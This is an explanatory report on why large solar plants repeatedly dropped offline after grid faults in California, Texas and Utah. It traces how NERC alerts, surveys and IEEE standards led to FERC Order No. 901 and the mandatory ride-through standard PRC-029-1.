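In April 2018 a splice failed on a 500-kilovolt line and one conductor fell onto another. In May material from a bird's nest caused a short circuit. Neither event involved fire, and both faults cleared normally. NERC and WECC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* (2019) lists much the same causes for the loss of solar output as for Canyon 2, plus trips on excess alternating current. For the first time, investigators could also see an effect from small systems on local lines. Demand on CAISO's grid appeared to jump by 130 megawatts in April and 100 in May, probably because rooftop solar had dropped out and customers were drawing more from the grid.

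These two events were a poor test of the second alert, which went out 11 days after the first event and 10 days before the other. Many of the affected plants were also too small to fall under NERC's standards and may never have received it. One plant showed that the earlier advice could work. Its owner had stopped the central controller from slowing the inverters' return, and the plant recovered much faster in April than it had after previous faults, though it still took a full second to start recovering. The owner wanted to eliminate momentary cessation but was waiting for the regional planner's approval.

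The San Fernando event came more than two years after the alert. A wire that shields a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and fell across the conductors below. The first fault, which cleared normally, cost 205 megawatts of solar output. Three minutes later operators tried to put one of the lines back into service, and the wire short-circuited all three of its conductors. Solar output fell by 1,000 megawatts. In NERC and WECC's *San Fernando Disturbance* (2020), the investigators traced 434 megawatts to momentary cessation, 69 to trips and 145 to other reductions. (They examined only the plants with the larger losses.)

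Three plants that entered service in 2013 and 2014 account for 345 of those 434 megawatts. Their inverters had a threshold of 0.875 per unit that nobody could reprogram, so the investigators expected the plants to respond the same way to every similar fault. The manufacturer no longer made that model, and NERC did not regard the remaining ones as a significant risk to the grid. NERC was concerned instead about plants whose owners could have eliminated momentary cessation with a fairly simple software change but had not. At least one owner made the change after the investigators called.

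### How the problem reached Texas

On May 9, 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, in West Texas, while one of its turbines was starting up. The resulting fault lasted three cycles. The gas plant lost 192 megawatts and several wind plants lost 36. Solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 megawatts, about a quarter of what solar was producing in Texas at the time. The grid's frequency fell to about 59.8 Hz.

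NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) sorts the lost solar output by cause:

| Cause | Solar output lost (MW) | When NERC first described it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of synchronism | 389 | 2018 |
| High voltage at the inverter | 269 | 2018 |
| Momentary cessation, slowed by the plant controller | 153 | 2017 |
| High voltage at a relay inside the plant | 147 | New in relays |
| False low frequency at the inverter | 48 | 2017 |
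| False low frequency at a relay inside the plant | 21 | New in relays |
| Unknown or not analyzed | 85 | |

NERC had already described the causes of 859 megawatts, or 77 percent of the loss. Another 168 megawatts, or 15 percent, came from an old mistake that now appeared in the relays protecting feeders, the lines that collect power from groups of inverters. These relays were set exactly on the PRC-024 curves. The owner of the plant that lost 147 megawatts could not tell investigators what the relays protected.

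The first repair did not cover the largest item on the list. Two large plants, one more than 200 miles from the fault, shut down because their inverters had a separate function that trips them when the timing of the voltage wave jumps by about 10 degrees. The five-second delay applied only to frequency trips, so it could not prevent these shutdowns. ERCOT (2022), the operator of the main Texas grid, concluded that other existing plants with the same manufacturer's inverters were probably susceptible too.

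The manufacturer had earlier told NERC that it could not correct the problem at existing plants, but the operator of the more distant plant asked it to. By June 2021 they had switched the function off on all 83 inverters, and the manufacturer agreed that other protective functions would keep the equipment safe. It shipped newer inverters with the function disabled, but removed it at existing plants only when the owner asked.

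False frequency readings also recurred on a smaller scale, in two cases. At a 50-megawatt plant, most of the inverters reported low frequency, and staff traced the trip to a setting of 58.2 Hz with a delay of only three cycles. The plant was too small for NERC's requirements to apply. In the other case, a feeder relay read 56.9 Hz when the grid was at about 59.8 Hz. The relay's manufacturer recommended a delay of at least five cycles, but somebody had set it to zero.

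Momentary cessation caused 153 megawatts of the loss at a pair of neighboring plants built in 2016. Their inverters met even the strictest version of the advice. They waited 0.2 seconds after the voltage recovered and then raised output by 500 percent per second, which should have restored full power in 0.4 seconds. But the plants' controllers limited the increase to about 8 megawatts per minute. One plant took 90 seconds to get close to its earlier output and the other took nearly five minutes. Neither recovered completely for nearly 18 minutes. When investigators asked about plans to fix this, the owner answered "N/A".

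On June 4, 2022, solar plants in Texas dropped out again, and conventional power plants tripped as well. The state lost 2,555 megawatts in total, 195 short of the 2,750 that its planners prepare for. In *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources*, NERC called the event nearly identical to the one at the same location in 2021. The Texas solar fleet had grown from about 7,200 megawatts at the time of the first event to 8,900 less than four months later, with another 25,000 under contract to connect by 2023. If new plants share the weaknesses of old ones, the same fault can stop more generation each year.

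Solar plants outside Texas dropped out too. Between June and August 2021, Southern California had four large-scale solar dropouts, according to NERC's *Report Highlights Criticality of Ensuring Reliable Operation of Inverter-Based Resources*. In 2023, nine solar plants in Utah lost 921 megawatts after a normal fault on a 345-kilovolt line. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* is shorter than its predecessors because investigators had already identified all the causes in earlier events.

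### Old causes and newly exposed ones

Fixing the false frequency trips may have exposed a second problem. An inverter that shuts down within 10 milliseconds on a false frequency reading is already off when the voltage spikes at the end of the fault. Some of the inverters that tripped on voltage in the Canyon 2 fire may therefore have been prone to voltage trips during the Blue Cut fire too, but shut down on frequency first. This is a guess, because some owners had also reported high-voltage trips at Blue Cut, and NERC and WECC did not say whether the same inverters tripped in both events.

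The clearest case is from Texas, where a tower failed about 40 miles north of Odessa on June 26, 2021, seven weeks after the first Odessa event. The line faulted, and automatic equipment tried to restore it twice, causing two more faults. Solar plants lost about 518 megawatts at the start and 179 megawatts half a minute later. Five plants lost more than 100 megawatts each, and three of them had also lost output in May. Two of those three share a site, where the owner had been updating the inverters between the two events. Together they lost 205 megawatts in May and 260 in June, when the inverters tripped on excess current and low voltage.

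NERC and Texas RE are inconsistent about what went wrong at this site in May. Their discussion of loss of synchronism gives that as the cause, but their detailed review of the plants gives high voltage and supports it with recordings from the inverters. The cause in June was excess current, which differs from both. The investigators wondered whether disabling one protective function would let another trip the inverter. Excess current was new to this plant, but NERC had listed it after the 2018 events, and it was the most common reason inverters tripped at San Fernando.

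Some of the newer failures came from inverters supplying reactive current when the grid didn't need it. NERC had been urging owners to replace momentary cessation with a steady supply of current during the fault, including reactive current, which helps raise low voltage. At the shared site the inverters did this in May 2021, but they kept supplying reactive current after the fault had cleared and the voltage was back to normal. That drove their own voltage above 1.3 per unit, a limit the manufacturer had fixed in the software, and they tripped. At another plant the inverters paused for a tenth of a second and then supplied reactive current to a grid that already had high voltage. The feeder relays opened, and the plant was down for an hour and 49 minutes. Supplying current through a fault is still better for the grid than stopping, and NERC and WECC had recorded plants doing it well in 2018,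 but someone has to tune the inverter, the plant controller and the protection together.

Investigators rarely have enough data to separate old causes from newly exposed ones more firmly. After San Fernando, no plant could supply a waveform recorded at an inverter, and some stored only one reading every five minutes. After Odessa in 2021, one plant could supply a waveform, but for most of the others investigators relied on fault codes and measurements taken at the edge of the plant. A fault code identifies the protective function that acted first, but not which one would have acted next.

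The evidence for plain repetition is much stronger. E&E News, a trade publication, counted nine solar units that failed or cut their output at Odessa in both 2021 and 2022. After the first event, the great majority of owners told investigators they had made no changes and planned none, and several said their plants had "operated as designed". In a sense they were right, because the inverters had followed their settings.

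The Blue Cut repair was unusually easy because it changed one setting in one manufacturer's inverters, and the manufacturer updated its whole fleet without waiting for owners to ask. Manufacturers did not do the same for later repairs. In 2022, inverters tripped on excess current, mainly those of one large manufacturer. Engineers developed new control software and confirmed in laboratory tests that it worked. But a technician had to install it at each plant, and only plants that requested the update received it, according to NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar*.

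Owners also had little legal reason to ask. PRC-024 dealt with voltage and frequency protection, so a plant could trip on excess current, reverse current or loss of synchronism without violating the standard. Even for voltage, NERC and Texas RE found that auditors checked a plant's paperwork and not its behavior. An owner could pass by documenting settings outside the no-trip zone, even if the plant had shut down while the voltage at its grid connection was inside that zone.

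## What did guidelines, alerts and voluntary standards achieve?

Between 2017 and 2025 NERC sent the industry five alerts about inverters and published guidelines on how inverters should perform. IEEE meanwhile rewrote one interconnection standard and wrote a new one. None of these could by itself make an owner change a setting. But each alert came with questions that companies had to answer, so there are figures on how much of the advice they took.

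### What owners answered in 2017 and 2018

The June 2017 alert asked owners of solar plants to work with their inverter manufacturers so that a false frequency reading could not trip the plant, and to have any inverter that used momentary cessation return to full output within five seconds. Owners had to report back by August 31. More than 6,200 megawatts of capacity, 37 percent of what owners reported, could trip on a false frequency reading. By the deadline, ten weeks after the alert, 68 percent of that capacity had a longer delay before tripping, according to NERC and WECC.

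The answers on momentary cessation were less encouraging. NERC's Ryan Quint wrote in ESIG's *Recent Bulk Power System Disturbances Involving Solar PV* that almost 80 percent of the solar capacity on the bulk power system used it. Planners had not expected this behavior from large plants.

Under the second, more demanding alert, issued in May 2018, owners were to eliminate momentary cessation where the equipment allowed, tighten its settings where it did not, and base their voltage protection on what the inverter could withstand instead of copying the PRC-024 curve. Most owners replied that they could switch momentary cessation off or improve it. Owners who did so would also have had to send grid planners a new computer model of the plant, but planners received almost none in the following months. *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability*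 concluded that it was unclear whether the owners had changed anything.

The alert had also missed much of the fleet, because only about half of the large-scale solar capacity in the West belonged to plants above NERC's 75 megavolt-ampere threshold, according to NERC's *BPS-Connected Inverter-Based Resource Modeling and Studies* (2020). NERC meant its advice for the smaller plants too, but did not know their settings or capabilities. Some owners covered by the alert refused to cooperate when planners followed up.

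In September 2018 NERC published a guideline with its full recommendations for inverter performance. Manufacturers, plant owners, grid operators and national laboratories had written it in the task force formed after the Blue Cut fire. It covered normal operation, behavior during faults, protection settings and monitoring. The webinars NERC ran on these subjects with three other organizations drew more than 1,000 participants. Quint explained in the ESIG article that NERC chose a guideline because it was trying to avoid prescriptive requirements and get reliable performance by other means.

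In a second guideline, issued in 2019, NERC encouraged grid owners to write the recommended performance into the conditions they already set for connecting a plant. In 2023, NERC judged that those conditions still lacked the detail needed to ensure that inverters performed reliably.

### Why a wrong model hides a failure

Before a large plant connects to the grid, planners simulate a fault on a nearby line, calculate how far the voltage falls at the plant, and use a mathematical model to predict how the plant will respond. If the simulated grid recovers, the plant can connect.

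In an invented example, 20 solar plants of 100 megawatts each stop supplying current when the voltage falls below 0.9 per unit, but their models show them stopping only below 0.5. When planners simulate a fault that pulls the voltage at all 20 plants down to 0.8, the plants keep supplying current, so the planners approve them and set aside no extra reserve. When the same fault happens on the real grid, the grid loses 2,000 megawatts. The planners had only the model to go by, so no step in the process would have revealed the error before the first real fault.

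Ordinary testing does not catch the error either. Engineers usually check a plant's model by making a small change, such as switching a capacitor or nudging the voltage target, and comparing the plant's response with the model's. These tests, the kind NERC's standards required at the time, never bring the voltage near 0.9 per unit, so a model with the wrong threshold passes. Verifying the threshold requires reading the inverter's settings or testing an identical inverter in a laboratory with a deep voltage dip.

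Inaccurate models resulted from how companies build solar plants. A developer picks the inverters, gets models from the manufacturers and often hires a consultant to combine them into a model of the whole plant. At that stage, Quint and colleagues write, the developer mainly wants approval to connect to the grid. Engineers may then change the settings during the connection study, while commissioning the plant and after it opens, without telling whoever keeps the model. The owner receives the finished plant with the original model, which is often the only one available.

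When grid operators started checking, they found few usable models. CAISO received 109 models in the first phase of a review and considered six of them acceptable by September 2019. Quint reported in *BPS-Connected Inverter-Based Resource Modeling* that Southern California Edison, which did its own review in 2019, found every model it received deficient. After the 2018 alert, some planners assured NERC that their updated models were correct, but even a cursory review by WECC found errors.

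Standard planning studies cannot show some failures even if every setting is right. To keep a simulation of a whole grid manageable, planners treat the three voltage waves as one smooth, balanced wave, so the simulation cannot show a trip caused by a jump in the timing of one phase. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulations calculate each wave moment by moment and can show such trips if the modeler included the protective function, but they are slow. An ERCOT study of the Texas Panhandle, with about 60 plant models, took about two and a half hours to simulate each fault.

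Better data changed the simulation results. NERC's task force first simulated the western grid with the same default settings for the large solar plants, which told them to stop when voltage fell below 0.9 per unit, wait half a second, then take a second to recover. After one fault in Northern California, about 7,000 megawatts of solar generation stopped. The voltage near some plants never rose above the threshold again, so they stayed off, and within a couple of seconds the voltage collapsed along a major transmission corridor. Only an automatic emergency scheme kept the simulated grid stable. The engineers then replaced the defaults with the settings that owners had reported after the 2018 alert. The grid stayed stable without the emergency scheme, and the frequency fell no lower than 59.63 Hz. With the settings that NERC recommended, the low point was 59.78 Hz.

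So the worst case had been somewhat too pessimistic, and the advice was worth following. But the second result depended on owners reporting their settings correctly and on plants outside NERC's jurisdiction behaving like those within it.

### What the later surveys found

NERC sent its third alert in March 2023, after the two large losses at Odessa. This time, every company that owned generators had to say whether it had solar plants on the bulk power system and, if so, fill in a worksheet of settings for each plant. NERC assumed that owners had this information at hand.

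Four days before the June 30 deadline, NERC had worksheets from 13 companies, about 6 percent of those that were supposed to send one. It extended the deadline by a month and received 1,149 responses, a rate of 97 percent. Most came from companies with no solar plants. Of the 217 companies with solar plants, all but three sent in worksheets.

The delay showed that many owners did not keep records of how their plants were set, and that some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the forms. Manufacturers often lost track of a plant once it opened, their support depended on service contracts that varied by project, and owners could change some settings without telling them. The completed forms also contained many misunderstandings. In one region, NERC asked whether the manufacturer's inverters had tripped inadvertently at other plants. The answer was no for about 4,000 megawatts,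 some 40 percent of the region's solar capacity, although those plants used equipment that had been involved in earlier disturbances.

NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Report* (2023) summarized the results and found that owners were not implementing its voluntary recommendations. The detailed figures are more mixed:

| What NERC had advised | Who was following the advice in 2023 |
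|---|---|
| Do not trip on an unfiltered frequency reading within a single cycle | 96% of frequency settings |
| Do not trip on a timing jump of less than about 30 degrees | About 78% of the solar fleet |
| Keep supplying both active and reactive current during a fault | About 73% of solar capacity |
| Do not restrict reactive power below what the equipment can supply | About 65% of plants |
| Return to full output within one second | About 40% of plants |
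| Set protection according to what the equipment can withstand | 32% of settings |

Two of the worst problems had become less common by 2023. In 2017, 37 percent of reported capacity was vulnerable to the false frequency trip, and in 2023 only 4 percent of frequency settings combined an unfiltered reading with a delay of less than a cycle. Voltage settings of the kind that had tripped inverters during the Canyon 2 fire were also rare, at 2 percent or less.

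The share of capacity using momentary cessation had fallen from almost 80 percent to 15 percent. New plants account for much of that, since manufacturers had switched to other designs. But large-scale solar capacity in the United States only about tripled in those years, so the share would still have been about 27 percent if no old plant had changed and no new one had used momentary cessation. Unless the two surveys measured different things, some owners of existing plants must have followed the advice. NERC did not separate old plants from new ones, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

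The most general advice did worst. Since 2018, NERC had advised owners to set their protection as wide as the equipment could tolerate, but two-thirds of settings were narrower. Many matched the PRC-024 curve exactly, which suggests that they were chosen to satisfy an auditor. A setting on the curve can also trip a plant during a disturbance it should survive under the standard, because the standard applies where the plant meets the grid, and the voltage at the inverters is often higher or lower.

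Plants totaling about 5,200 megawatts had settings inside the no-trip zone, and all of them were large enough for PRC-024 to be mandatory. Some of the voltage settings may still have complied, because voltage at the inverter differs from voltage at the grid connection. Frequency is nearly the same in both places, so that explanation does not cover the frequency settings, which accounted for more than 3,600 megawatts. The standard excuses documented equipment limits, but some owners were probably still breaking a binding rule, and neither they nor their auditors had noticed.

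#### The 2024 survey of plant models

The fourth alert, in June 2024, dealt with models. NERC again extended the deadline, from September 2 to November 1, because so few owners had replied. NERC (2025) published the results the following April.

For 150 plants, its staff compared the settings that owners said were in the field with those in the model file each owner had supplied and in the planners' model of the whole grid. The table gives the percentage of plants where the values matched.

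| Setting in the field | Matches the owner's model file | Matches the model of the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in grid frequency | 87% | 87% |
| How strongly it cuts output when the frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
| How strongly it raises output when the frequency is low | 41% | 46% |
| Low voltage at which it switches to its fault behavior | 38% | 27% |
| High voltage at which it switches to its fault behavior | 52% | 37% |

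The fourth row matters most for a repeat of Blue Cut. For nearly three-quarters of the plants, either the planners' model had the wrong voltage or the owner had reported the wrong one. Some of the errors may well be in the worksheets, since owners had understood the previous survey poorly. Either way, nobody could confidently predict how those plants would behave in a fault.

Planners are supposed to get both a standard model and the manufacturer's own model of each plant, but only 7 percent of owners had submitted both, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date*. Sixty-six percent of protection settings were narrower than the equipment allowed, nearly the same share as the year before.

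Hundreds of owners were struggling to answer questions about their equipment, but the 2025 results suggest another way to get the answers. The five largest manufacturers had supplied 83.1 percent of the capacity that owners reported, so most of the questions could have gone to them.

#### The Level 3 alert

On May 20, 2025, NERC issued its strongest kind of notice. According to NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), the major events it had analyzed since 2016 added up to more than 15,000 megawatts of unexpected generation losses. Planning studies had predicted none of these losses, and NERC could not reproduce the events in its own studies.

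The alert listed four essential actions. Grid owners and planners should publish specific requirements for how inverter-based plants behave in normal operation and after a disturbance. Planners should check that the models they accept match real equipment and review the plants already running on their systems. Plant owners should keep accurate models and records and check their plants after every firmware update. An update can silently restore the factory settings, which would undo an earlier repair.

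Recipients had a week to acknowledge the alert and until August 18 to answer a short list of questions. A grid owner that had not yet published the requirements could answer 2025, 2026, 2027 or "No Plans to Update". In February 2026 Texas RE was planning to follow up with owners and planners in its region about their responses, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026).

A month before the alert, NERC noted in a footnote to the survey results that even a Level 3 alert contains only voluntary actions. It suggested that FERC could close the gaps more efficiently, and make the remedy mandatory, by updating the standard interconnection agreement.

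### What the IEEE standards changed

IEEE addressed small generators first. Under the 2003 version of IEEE 1547, a generator had to disconnect within 0.16 seconds if the voltage fell below half its normal value or the frequency fell below 59.3 Hz. On a grid with thousands of rooftop systems, that rule meant they would all disconnect at once in an emergency.

IEEE 1547-2018 reversed this. It requires equipment on local lines to ride through disturbances and defines three performance categories from which a utility or regulator can choose. Category III, the most demanding for moderate voltage dips, requires equipment to keep supplying current for 20 seconds when the voltage is 0.8 per unit and for 10 seconds when it is 0.6. If the voltage falls below 0.5 per unit, the equipment has to stop supplying current but stay connected, ready to resume.

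IEEE 1547-2018 requires momentary cessation in deep dips for Category III and allows it for the other two categories, while NERC advised large plants to stop using it in a guideline published the same year. The two positions are compatible because faults affect the two kinds of equipment differently. A deep dip on a neighborhood line usually means that the fault is close by, and a rooftop inverter that keeps feeding it can interfere with the utility's protection. On the high-voltage grid, a fault lowers the voltage over hundreds of miles, and the grid needs the current from large plants. These plants needed a standard of their own, as NERC had suggested after Blue Cut.

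IEEE published that standard, IEEE 2800-2022, nearly six years after the fire. Its working group had about 175 members, including manufacturers, plant owners, utilities and researchers. The standard defines zones of voltage and the time for which a plant must remain connected in each. For solar and battery plants the times are mostly much longer than in PRC-024-2:

| Voltage during the dip (per unit) | PRC-024-2: may not trip for (seconds) | IEEE 2800, solar and batteries (seconds) | IEEE 2800, wind (seconds) | May the plant stop supplying current under IEEE 2800? |
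|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.5 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.16 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.16 | Yes |

IEEE 2800, in the last column, closes the gap that had let solar owners treat momentary cessation as compliant. It allows a plant to stop supplying current only when the voltage falls below a tenth of normal, and requires the plant to start again within five cycles of the voltage returning. At Blue Cut the usual threshold was nine-tenths. A fault pulls the voltage below a tenth only very close to where it happens, so even if every plant used that threshold, only a few could stop at once.

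Other clauses match causes found in the investigations. A plant has to ride through a jump of up to 25 degrees in the timing of the voltage wave, measured across the three phases together. This rules out the 10-degree trip function that shut down two large plants at Odessa. After a fault, the plant has to restore its power within one second unless the grid operator specifies another time. The requirements also apply to the whole plant, normally where it connects to the grid, so good inverters are not enough if a relay or the plant's central controller holds back the output.

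That last feature makes compliance with the standard hard to test. A laboratory can put one inverter through a simulated fault, but not 300 megawatts of inverters, cables and transformers, and grid operators do not want to short-circuit a 500-kilovolt line to run a test. IEEE therefore started a companion document, P2800.2, on how to verify that a plant complies. It combines laboratory tests of a single inverter, a check of the plant's design using verified models, inspection of the finished plant and monitoring after it opens. Without this document, each grid operator has to decide for itself what counts as proof. IEEE had not finished P2800.2 when the first grid operators began adopting IEEE 2800, and it is now revising the main standard.

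#### Adoption in Texas

After the two big Odessa events, ERCOT had more reason than most grid operators to act. In January 2023, it proposed adding the ride-through requirements of IEEE 2800 to its operating rules, for existing plants as well as new ones. Owners objected strongly to including existing plants. Some said that their equipment could not meet the requirements, that the manufacturer no longer supported it, or that a retrofit would be too expensive for the plant. The dispute lasted until September 2024, when the Texas utility regulator approved a version that requires new plants to meet the IEEE requirements and existing plants to get as much ride-through as they can from their equipment, mainly by changing software and settings.

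In 2025, losses from ride-through failures in Texas stayed below 500 megawatts per event, according to the ERCOT minutes, far less than in the two big Odessa events. One year without a large loss does not prove that the rule worked, since the size of a loss depends heavily on where a fault happens and how much sun there is. The minutes also report that some plant controllers measured the grid's frequency wrongly during faults and stopped turbines and inverters from working properly. NERC's 2017 advice had addressed the same kind of error in inverters.

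### Why one repair spread and general advice did not

NERC used the same kind of alert for the five-second delay and for the advice to set protection according to equipment capability. The delay reached two-thirds of the affected capacity in ten weeks, but after five years only one-third of settings followed the advice.

One difference is that the frequency repair required action from only one manufacturer, which knew where its inverters were, while the later advice went to hundreds of owners. Each owner had to find out what its equipment could do, ask for help from a manufacturer that might no longer be under contract, and arrange the change. The companies that NERC had the authority to question often knew the least about the inverters.

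The two requests also differed in how much judgment they required. It is easy to check whether a five-second delay has been added, but setting protection "as wide as the equipment can tolerate" requires an engineer's judgment about every model of inverter. An owner who does nothing can sincerely believe that the present settings are as wide as is safe. Wider limits also put the owner's equipment at some risk, however small, to benefit the grid as a whole, whereas the frequency delay cost nothing and spared owners from losing output for no reason.

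The third obstacle was paperwork. Owners who change how a plant behaves in a fault may have to submit a new model and wait for planners to study it, and NERC itself advised studying such changes first. The owner in California waited after the 2018 events. Engineers told NERC's task force that some owners had changed equipment without updating their models because they did not think the change was a "material modification", the term in FERC's connection rules for a change that requires a new study. When owners do this, the planners' model is wrong.

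Advice is therefore most likely to work when it names a setting and goes to the party that controls that setting. The later alerts named more settings, but they did not go to the parties that controlled them. In 2025, NERC was still asking owners to require better support in their contracts with manufacturers.

Some good evidence supports the industry's case for flexibility. NERC changed its recovery target twice within three years. If it had put the first target, five seconds, into a binding standard, owners would have spent money to meet a figure that the engineers soon abandoned. The best setting can also vary from place to place. In the task force's simulations of the western grid, a solar plant that prioritized active current tripped because the local voltage stayed low. Prioritizing reactive current raised the voltage and let the power return quickly. The engineers recommended that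 approach for the area and told planners elsewhere to do their own studies. Many of the plants still using momentary cessation in 2023 may have had older inverters that physically could not stop using it. The most damaging setting, the 57 Hz trip, came from owners and manufacturers reading a binding table too literally.

These are good reasons for a standard with adjustable values, exemptions for old equipment and regular revision, which is roughly what IEEE 2800 provides. They are weaker reasons for leaving the choice to each owner. NERC's surveys did not show that engineers had tuned the fleet to local conditions. Recovery times ranged from one second to several minutes, many voltage settings were copied from the edge of a compliance curve or rounded to whole numbers, and many owners had to ask someone else how their plants were set.

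## How did the findings become binding rules?

In October 2023, a little over seven years after the Blue Cut fire, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for inverter-based resources. Order No. 901 cites 12 events between August 2016 and March 2022 in which inverter-based plants stopped or cut their output after a fault that had cleared normally. The average loss was about 1,000 megawatts. Seven are the California and Texas events from Blue Cut to the second Odessa event, four happened in Southern California in the summer of 2021, and the last involved wind plants. FERC added the 2022 loss at Odessa and the one in Utah, which NERC had reported on after FERC proposed the order in November 2022.

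FERC also cited simulations from early 2018 in which a single fault in the West stopped more than 9,000 megawatts of solar output. NERC's later simulations were less alarming, so the actual events are the stronger evidence.

NERC already had nine projects under way to revise standards that affected inverters, and IEEE had published its standard for large plants. Earlier in 2023, FERC had changed its model interconnection agreements to require new plants to ride through disturbances. FERC judged these efforts insufficient because NERC's projects were at an early stage, the IEEE standards were voluntary, and the new interconnection terms applied only to plants that had not yet connected. It also expected the separate efforts to produce inconsistent results without a common plan.

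By then, NERC had also revised one binding rule, its standard on protection settings. The third version, PRC-024-3, became enforceable on October 1, 2022. It prohibited protection from tripping a plant or making it "cease injecting current" inside the no-trip zone. This addressed the argument that momentary cessation was not a trip. But the standard still covered only protection settings, and the Utah plants dropped out six months after it took effect.

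Order No. 901 told NERC to fill gaps in four areas, with staggered deadlines:

| Area | What the new standards had to achieve | Deadline for NERC to file |
|---|---|---|
| Performance requirements | Plants ride through disturbances and recover quickly | November 4, 2024 |
| Data sharing | Plants record disturbances, and owners share the recordings | November 4, 2024 |
| | Planners and operators receive accurate data on all inverter-based plants, including small ones in aggregate | November 4, 2025 |
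| Model validation | Owners and planners check models against real equipment and update them | November 4, 2025 |
| Planning and operational studies | Studies use the validated models | November 4, 2026 |

FERC left the compliance dates to NERC but said that all the standards should be enforceable well before 2030. In a separate order in November 2022, FERC had told NERC to register the owners of smaller plants that together affect the grid. The ride-through standard now applies to plants that connect at 60 kilovolts or above and have a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes, down from 75 megavolt-amperes. FERC estimated that the standard would cover 591 owners of larger plants and 781 owners of smaller ones.

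### The three standards

NERC developed three complementary standards to meet the first deadline. PRC-028-1 requires plants to record what happens during a disturbance. Sequence-of-event recorders log when breakers and other devices operate, fault recorders capture the voltage and current waves, and dynamic disturbance recorders track slower changes over a longer period. The existing standard had required dynamic disturbance recorders only for generators of at least 500 megavolt-amperes, or 300 megavolt-amperes in very large plants, so most solar plants had none.

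When a plant's output drops unexpectedly, PRC-030-1 requires the owner to find the cause and correct it. The owner may notice the failure or a grid operator may point it out, according to i2X FIRST's *NERC PRC-029 Implementation, Experience, and Recommended Practices* (2026), the notes of a forum run by the US Department of Energy.

NERC's standard PRC-029-1, *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources*, defines the performance that owners must achieve and makes them responsible for both the "design and operation" of the plant. Documented settings satisfied auditors under PRC-024, but owners must now also keep recordings from real disturbances that show the plant rode through. NERC grades a design that falls short as a "lower" violation and a failure to ride through a real disturbance as "severe".

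Its clauses match the causes that investigators had found:

| What stopped the plants | When NERC first described it | What PRC-029-1 requires |
|---|---|---|
| False frequency readings | 2017 | Ride through frequency changes of up to 5 Hz per second, averaged over at least 0.1 second and not calculated while a fault starts or clears |
| Momentary cessation | 2017 | Keep supplying current unless the voltage falls below a tenth of normal |
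| Slow recovery because of the plant's controller | 2017 | Restore power within one second, unless grid operators or planners specify otherwise |
| Loss of synchronism | 2018 | Do not trip because of it |
| Inverters raising their own voltage after a fault | 2021 | Do not push the voltage at the main transformer beyond the limits |

The averaging rule in the first row would have mattered at Blue Cut. In the earlier example, a 20-degree jump produces a false 3.3 Hz drop within one cycle, a rate of about 200 Hz per second. Under the rule, an owner cannot use that reading to excuse a trip. The standard excuses a trip caused by a timing jump only if the jump exceeds 25 degrees and comes from switching on the grid, not from a fault.

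Because the standard applies to the outcome, it also covers causes it does not name. PRC-024 did not prohibit an excess-current trip inside the PRC-029-1 limits, but such a trip is now a violation unless an exception or exemption applies.

### Example: a plant in a voltage dip

PRC-029-1 sets a minimum time that a plant must last at each level of voltage, measured on the grid side of its main transformer. For solar and battery plants, the low-voltage part of the table looks like this:

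| Voltage (per unit) | What the plant must do | Minimum time before it may trip (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.05 | Keep delivering its power | No limit |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Keep supplying current to support the voltage | 6.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Same | 3.0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Same | 1.2 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Same | 0.32 |
| Below 0.1 | Stay connected; may stop supplying current if necessary to avoid tripping | 0.32 |

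Suppose a 300-megawatt solar plant is at full output when a fault on a nearby line pulls its voltage down to 0.2 per unit. Protective equipment clears the fault in four cycles, or 0.067 seconds. The voltage then stays at 0.6 for 0.3 seconds and at 0.8 for 0.5 seconds before it returns to 0.95.

The plant has spent 0.067 seconds below 0.25 per unit voltage, where the minimum ride-through time is 0.32 seconds. It has spent 0.367 seconds below 0.7 per unit (minimum 3.0 seconds) and 0.867 seconds below 0.9 per unit (minimum 6.0 seconds). Because each time is shorter than its minimum, the plant is not allowed to trip at any point.

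It doesn't have to deliver 300 megawatts during the dip. If its inverters can supply 1.1 times their rated current, the most power they can deliver at 0.2 per unit is

300 × 0.2 × 1.1 = 66 megawatts.

By default the standard gives priority to reactive current, which supports the voltage, so the power may fall even further. But the plant has to keep supplying current. Its voltage returns to the normal range 0.867 seconds after the fault began, so it must restore its output to 300 megawatts, or whatever the sunlight then allows, within another second. A plant controller that limited the increase to 8 megawatts per minute, like those at two plants in the first Odessa event, would need more than half an hour to raise output from zero to 300 megawatts.

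Power lines often fault more than once because automatic equipment tries to put a line back into service while the cause is still there. PRC-029-1 therefore adds up the time spent at low voltage over ten seconds and requires a plant to survive up to four separate dips in that window. Four faults of four cycles (0.067 seconds) each put the plant below 0.25 per unit for a total of 0.267 seconds. That is under the 0.32-second limit, so the plant must not trip, but it may trip on a fifth dip. If each fault lasts five cycles, the plant may trip near the end of the fourth, when the total passes 0.32 seconds.

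### How the rule was contested

A NERC standard normally needs a two-thirds majority in a weighted vote of industry representatives. In 2024, PRC-029-1 and the new version of PRC-024 failed their third ballot as FERC's November deadline approached. NERC's board then used a special procedure available only when a ballot fails on a matter that FERC has ordered NERC to address. That September, NERC held a technical conference for manufacturers, owners and others to discuss the dispute.

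NERC made two concessions after the conference. It dropped the ride-through limits it had considered that were stricter than those in IEEE 2800, because industry objected. It also let owners of old plants seek exemptions from the frequency requirements, because a significant number of installed inverters had hardware that could not comply. FERC had mentioned exemptions only from the voltage requirements. Industry approved the standards on the fourth ballot, and NERC filed them on November 4, the day they were due.

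FERC's deadline mattered because, without an order requiring the standard, the board could not have used the special procedure, and owners who voted no would have faced little pressure to settle.

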